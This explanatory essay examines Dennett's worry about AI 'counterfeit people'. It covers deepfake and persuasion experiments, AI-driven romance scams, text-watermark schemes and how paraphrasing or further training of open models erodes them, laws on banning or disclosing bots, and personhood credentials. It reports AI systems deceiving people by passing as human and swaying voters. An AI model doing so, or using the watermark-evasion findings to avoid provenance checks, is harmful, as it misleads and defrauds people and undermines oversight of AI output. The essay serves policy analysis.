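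Randomised experiments are better at isolating a cause. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, warned only some participants about fake political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve genuine videos and no better at spotting fakes. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed people a fake video of Barack Obama. Few viewers were deceived, but many were left unsure, and those who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less.

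Dishonest politicians can benefit from such doubts. *The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2024) describes experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in which politicians won back some support by falsely dismissing a written report of a scandal as misinformation. This did not work when there was video. All these experiments measured reactions within minutes, so they show that talk of fakes *can* cause doubt, but not that years of it have made whole societies less trusting.

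Repeated surveys can track trust over time, but they cannot isolate AI's effect on it. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025). It was still 34% in Pew's survey of 2023 and 2024. Trust in news has also been flat recently, at 40% across dozens of countries for three years, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*.

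If counterfeit people had caused a general collapse of trust by then, these figures should show it, but they might not show a smaller or more local loss. Someone can believe that most people are decent and still suspect every new profile on a dating app, and neither survey covers that kind of suspicion.

### Is the harm old, small or manageable?

Tim Sommers objects that the harms Dennett feared are already here and do not require convincing AI. The fraud figures support him, as does the long fall in trust before chatbots. A commenter under Schliesser's post similarly doubted that AI would do more than make fraud slightly more efficient. Swindlers on dating apps were already persuading lonely people to send money.

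"Slightly" is doubtful, because romance fraud by hand takes enormous labour. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited estimates that criminal gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. A gang that can replace those workers with software can approach many more victims, including those who were never worth a worker's time. Danaher, who also worried about armies of counterfeit people, says in Philosophical Disquisitions that they are easier to enlarge and control than armies of real people.

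Schliesser has more faith in institutions. He argues that societies have long been in an arms race with identity thieves and already use passwords, two-step logins and passports against them. Politicians still vote in person, and people still have to turn up to get married. Another commenter added that a counterfeit date won't show up at the restaurant.

This works where someone can check a person's identity before acting on a request. A bank can demand identification before it moves money, and the Hong Kong company could have required a second check by telephone. But r/changemyview had no such check, and most political argument online takes place in similar settings. Schliesser's point that democracies rely on parties and the press to make up for what voters do not know is a better defence, though only if those institutions can tell what real voters think. Westwood's cheap AI survey respondents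 threaten that ability.

On elections, the sceptics have had the stronger case so far. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and that low demand limits their effect. If so, producing more of them more cheaply would change little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that about half of the AI content they examined was not meant to deceive, and that the rest would have been cheap to produce without AI.

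That evidence mostly concerns posts and videos, but a counterfeit person can also hold a conversation. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. In the United States, supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about ten points. The participants had agreed to take part and had little to distract them from the replies, so a campaign should expect smaller effects. They also knew that they were talking to an AI, which supports Danaher's view that AI can manipulate people without passing as human.

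Schliesser also worried that fear of deception would lead governments and companies to overreact by closing off open networks and building a surveillance society to keep the fakes out. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) lists false alarms among the basic difficulties of detection, since every detector of fake speech will label some genuine speech as fake. Anyone who relies on one will eventually hang up on a real person, which is a milder form of the same overreaction.

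## Could counterfeit people be outlawed?

Governments can require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, and by late 2026 many do. Dennett went much further, calling for hidden marks on AI output and prison for people who got around them. Such marks now exist, but they work worst in online conversation, where he thought people were most exposed. The American bill that came closest to the prison terms he wanted was reduced to a requirement to write a report.

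### Marks, liability and prison

In the passages Daily Nous quotes, Dennett says computer scientists can create "almost indelible patterns" for AI output. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts a fake message with a warning. Anyone who disabled the marks, or passed along technology without them, would face "horrific penalties". Dennett wanted AI companies to be strictly liable for any misuse of their products "and of the products of their products", meaning a victim would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. According to Crispin Sartwell in Splice Today, Dennett wanted life in prison for people who counterfeit people.

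Strict liability fits badly with the long prison sentences in this remedy. It is an ordinary way to make companies pay for harm, and Schliesser notes that it is already common in product law. But courts rarely imprison people for years unless they knew what they were doing. For example, a shopkeeper who unknowingly passes on a forged note commits no crime.

The phrase about "products of their products" is the most radical part. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't know what strangers will build with it, so under this rule few companies would dare to publish one.

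The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had made a similar demand in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), where one of his four laws is that AI "should not counterfeit humanity". He likened the makers of deceptive chatbots to forgers before Dennett or Harari did, and warned that human relationships could lose their value as a currency does when too much false money circulates. Another of his laws would require every AI system to identify its creator, controller and owner. Dennett's watermark would not provide this information, so a victim who learned that a caller was a machine still wouldn't know whom to sue.

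### Why copiers refuse banknotes

Dennett's model for the watermark was the EURion constellation, a pattern on many of the world's banknotes. In *The EURion Constellation* (2002), Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described how a colour copier detects it. The copier searches for five circles, each a millimetre across and usually yellow. They show up well in the blue part of the scanned image, so a simple filter can find them. If they form the right constellation, the copier will not copy the page.

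*Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) distinguishes this from the later software in image editors and home printers, which central banks organised. *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (Bank for International Settlements, 2004) describes a group of 27 central banks and note printers whose technology several leading manufacturers had adopted voluntarily. By 2008 every major maker of inkjet printers was cooperating, according to *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), a draft the companies had agreed on.

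The arrangement works because few parties have to agree. Each currency has one issuer, or a handful, and a small number of companies make most of the copiers and printers. Refusing to copy banknotes also barely inconveniences honest customers. Dennett's plan would need the same cooperation from everyone who can build or modify a language model.

Dennett did not address a deeper difference between protecting currency and his proposal. Central banks mark real money themselves, while his proposal depends on the makers of the fakes to mark them. If a developer ignores the rule, a detector can't tell its unmarked text from something a person wrote.

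### A watermark made of word choices

A text watermark has to be hidden in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every candidate a probability at each step. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermark design in 2023 that uses these probabilities. At each step, a secret key and the preceding text determine how the vocabulary is split into two groups, assumed here to be equal halves, and the model favours one of them. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the splits and count how many tokens came from the favoured halves.

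Someone writing without the key picks favoured words about half the time. If *g* of a text's *T* words are favoured, the score is

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

The top of the fraction is the excess over what chance would produce, and the bottom is the usual size of chance variation. A text with 130 favoured words out of 200 scores about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. A chat message with 13 out of 20 has the same proportion but scores only 1.3, a score that about one unmarked message in eight would match or beat. Combining twenty such messages from one account would give 260 favoured words out of 400 and raise the score to 6, but whoever ran the test would need both the messages and the key.

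Rewriting weakens the mark without necessarily destroying it. If an editor replaces half of the 200 words at random, the text still has about 115 favoured words, and the score drops to 2.1. Getting back to 4.2 would then take four times as much text. Adobe Experience League describes follow-up work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that also found the mark could survive paraphrasing, though detectors sometimes needed much more text.

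OpenAI announced its own version, textGrain, in October 2026. Its lead author gave an example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance of "warm" is still 50%, but anyone who knows which key was used can check whether the text favors the words that key made more likely.

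OpenAI's watermark detector works well on long, unedited text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that it caught about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of one false alarm per hundred unmarked passages. But at 400 tokens, according to 樊, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. Detection probably falls so steeply because each word also helps determine the splits that follow it.

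The French company Mistral reported better results on 2 December. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91–95% with one false alarm per thousand human-written passages. If a phone giving Dennett's warnings checked a hundred such passages a day, it would raise a false alarm daily at OpenAI's target rate and every ten days at Mistral's.

No phone does this yet. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and institutions use its text detector, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarks "early technologies with significant limitations". Each company has its own mark, and a phone would need to recognise all of them. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists a detector that works across companies as a goal. The EU's code of practice also exempts text under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, and most chat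 messages are shorter than that.

Even a reliable mark would often appear on messages from real people. Someone who asks Anthropic's model Claude to correct the grammar in a letter may send a letter that carries Claude's mark. United Nations University also describes research in which attackers put false marks on human writing. If phones treated every mark as proof of a fake, people who use AI to polish their writing in a second language would be among those wrongly flagged.

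Openly released models are a harder problem because whoever runs one controls how it picks words and can leave out the watermarking step, as *MarkTune* (2025) points out. Researchers have therefore tried training the mark into the model itself. In the tests in *OpenStamp* (2026), every such mark weakened when the model was trained further. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its own method, with a 5% false alarm rate, still caught 70% of marked texts after a short round of further training but only 37% after a longer one, compared with 23% for the best rival method.

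Anyone who wants a counterfeit person can choose one of these models. LLaMa 3.1, which did well in the Turing tests, has been free to download since 2024.

### What happened to the forgers

Schliesser and Tim Worstall argued that rulers punished forgery largely to protect their own power and revenue. That raises the question of whose revenue a ban on counterfeit people would protect. Worstall suggested distinguishing an AI that fakes being human from one that is objectionable only because of who made it. Dennett's liability rules could easily blur that distinction, because a large company can afford insurance and lawyers and a small developer often can't. His 2019 proposal to license operators carries the same risk.

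Penalties for forgery later became lighter. Schliesser suspects that lawmakers came to see that successful forgeries met a social need, and that a society with many centres of power could tolerate them better than a king could. English history suggests a more practical reason. Juries hesitated to send people to hang for forging a note, and in 1830 hundreds of bankers petitioned Parliament to stop hanging forgers because the death penalty made convictions so hard to get. Parliament ended hanging for most forgeries in 1832 and for the rest in 1837.

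"Horrific penalties" for counterfeiting people could fail in the same way. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. A jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, but the federal communications regulator fined him $6 million and reached a $1 million settlement with the telephone company that carried the calls.

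Society's overall losses from forged money are now "generally limited", according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the central banks' group CBCDG, although whoever accepts a bad note bears the whole loss. The low losses are consistent with Schliesser's view that forgery was never much of a threat, but also with the possibility that a century or two of better notes and policing has worked.

### From felony to study

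A Tennessee bill went further than Dennett in one respect. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455, Senate Bill 1493* would have made knowingly training AI to "simulate a human being" a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison. People harmed could have sued for $150,000 without proving how much they had lost. The bill made no exception for AI that discloses it is AI, so it followed the stricter reading of "counterfeit". But the word "knowingly" ruled out strict liability, and the bill punished only training such AI, not passing it along.

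The bill was also oddly drafted. Its definition of a chatbot excluded customer-service bots and video game characters, but the offence covered all artificial intelligence, so the exclusion apparently had no effect. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that these products are meant to simulate human conversation, and that the bill would make criminals of companies whose voice assistants are clearly labelled. This is a fair objection to any ban that follows the strict reading.

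In April 2026 legislators replaced the felony with a study. The House approved this 88–0 and the Senate 26–4, and the governor signed it on 22 May, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The report is due by 31 January 2027. *Research Plan* (2026), by TACIR, the state commission doing the study, is about suicide, delusions and emotional dependence, especially among children, and doesn't discuss people mistaking AI for humans. In the same session, though, Tennessee banned chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, which outlaws one kind of counterfeit person.

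### Laws that require disclosure

Most other laws only require disclosure. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which maintain a relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Washington's law also requires providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Nine of the laws, including Washington's, take effect in 2027.

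Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable form. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not these duties, though it allowed extra time to add marks to the output of older systems. OpenAI is turning its text watermark on by default only in the EU. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises marks worldwide for models launched since 2 August.

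China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. In December 2025 its internet regulator also proposed rules for human-like AI, including a ban on services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. That draft treated some imitations as harmful even when the user knows they are AI.

| Rule | Ban or disclosure? | Who is liable? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's proposal, 2023 | Ban | Makers and those who pass fakes along | Up to life in prison |
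| Tennessee bill as introduced | Ban | Anyone who knowingly trains the AI | 15 to 60 years in prison; damages |
| Tennessee law as enacted | Neither; orders a study | Nobody | None |
| California bot law, 2019 | Ban on hiding that a bot is a bot in order to sell or sway votes | Whoever uses the bot | Civil penalties |
| New York companion law, 2025 | Disclosure | Operator | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California companion law, 2026 | Disclosure | Operator | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
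| Washington companion law, 2027 | Disclosure, and a ban on claiming to be human | Provider | Civil action under consumer law |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure and hidden marks | Providers and professional users | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's draft rules, 2025 | Disclosure, and a ban on imitating elderly users' relatives | Provider | Warnings, then suspension of the service |

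California's 2019 law is closest to the lenient version of Dennett's idea, since it punishes only the deceptive use of bots. But it places no duty on the platforms where bots operate, so it doesn't address the passing along of counterfeit people.

### Lying bots and free speech

A broad ban would raise First Amendment problems in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. The justices left room for punishing lies that cheat people out of money, and California's 2019 law is limited to fairly similar cases. A law against every bot that claims to be human would also cover satire, fiction and art.

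Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that enforcing a rule against bots means deciding which accounts are bots, and that a person wrongly accused may have to give up anonymity to prove they are human. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had made much the same complaint about an early draft of California's law. Losing anonymity could harm a dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner more than meeting a bot would.

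A duty to disclose is easier to defend in court, but it works better against some uses of AI than others. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as skilled staff. Telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut sales by almost 80%, because customers then found the same bot less knowledgeable and less caring. People have had years to get used to chatbots since then, so the effect may be smaller now.

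Labels seem to weaken arguments much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although most believed the label. This fits the election experiments in which people changed their minds while knowing they were talking to an AI. Disclosure rules therefore protect customers more than voters. Salespeople also have a strong reason to break them, and criminal gangs will ignore them.

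### Proving that one is human

If fakes won't reliably carry a mark, real people could carry one instead, as real banknotes do. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) propose a version of this in *Personhood Credentials*. Someone visits an issuer, perhaps a government office, and shows that they are a person who has not enrolled before. The issuer puts a digital credential on their phone. When a website requires proof, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The person has one pseudonym per website, so a site can ban a troublemaker, but two sites can't match their records to find out that they share a visitor.

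This would still let one person run one bot, but it would make running many bots expensive, because each account would need a different human behind it. It works even on a three-word message because it doesn't rely on a detector. It also doesn't restrict AI that doesn't pose as human.

The best-known working system is World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It scans people's irises to check that each person signs up only once. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had gathered in Kenya. The 2024 proposal doesn't depend on biometrics, but any version needs an issuer whom people trust, and that issuer would be able to refuse someone a credential.

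Schliesser, who fears a surveillance society, borrowed the phrase "road to serfdom" from the economist Friedrich Hayek to describe how people trying to avoid one danger can lock themselves into a worse outcome that nobody intended. Identity checks could become universal this way without anyone imposing them everywhere at once. Banks might ask for proof first, then dating apps, then any forum that had been through an embarrassing incident. In May 2025, soon after the secret experiment on r/changemyview came to light, Reddit's chief executive said the company would use outside services to check that users were human, while promising to protect their anonymity.

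Strict liability for passing along counterfeit people would speed this up. A platform that had to pay for every fake it carried, whether or not it could have known, would want everyone to prove they were real people. A narrower rule could require proof only where a false person can do serious damage, such as answering an official survey or opening hundreds of accounts, and not for ordinary conversation. Schliesser wanted carefully calibrated laws, with regulators taking expert testimony before they acted.

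A credential also doesn't show who is typing, only that a person once enrolled. That person can lend or sell it, or hand it to an AI. The gangs that force people to run online scams already hold many thousands of people captive and could use their credentials.
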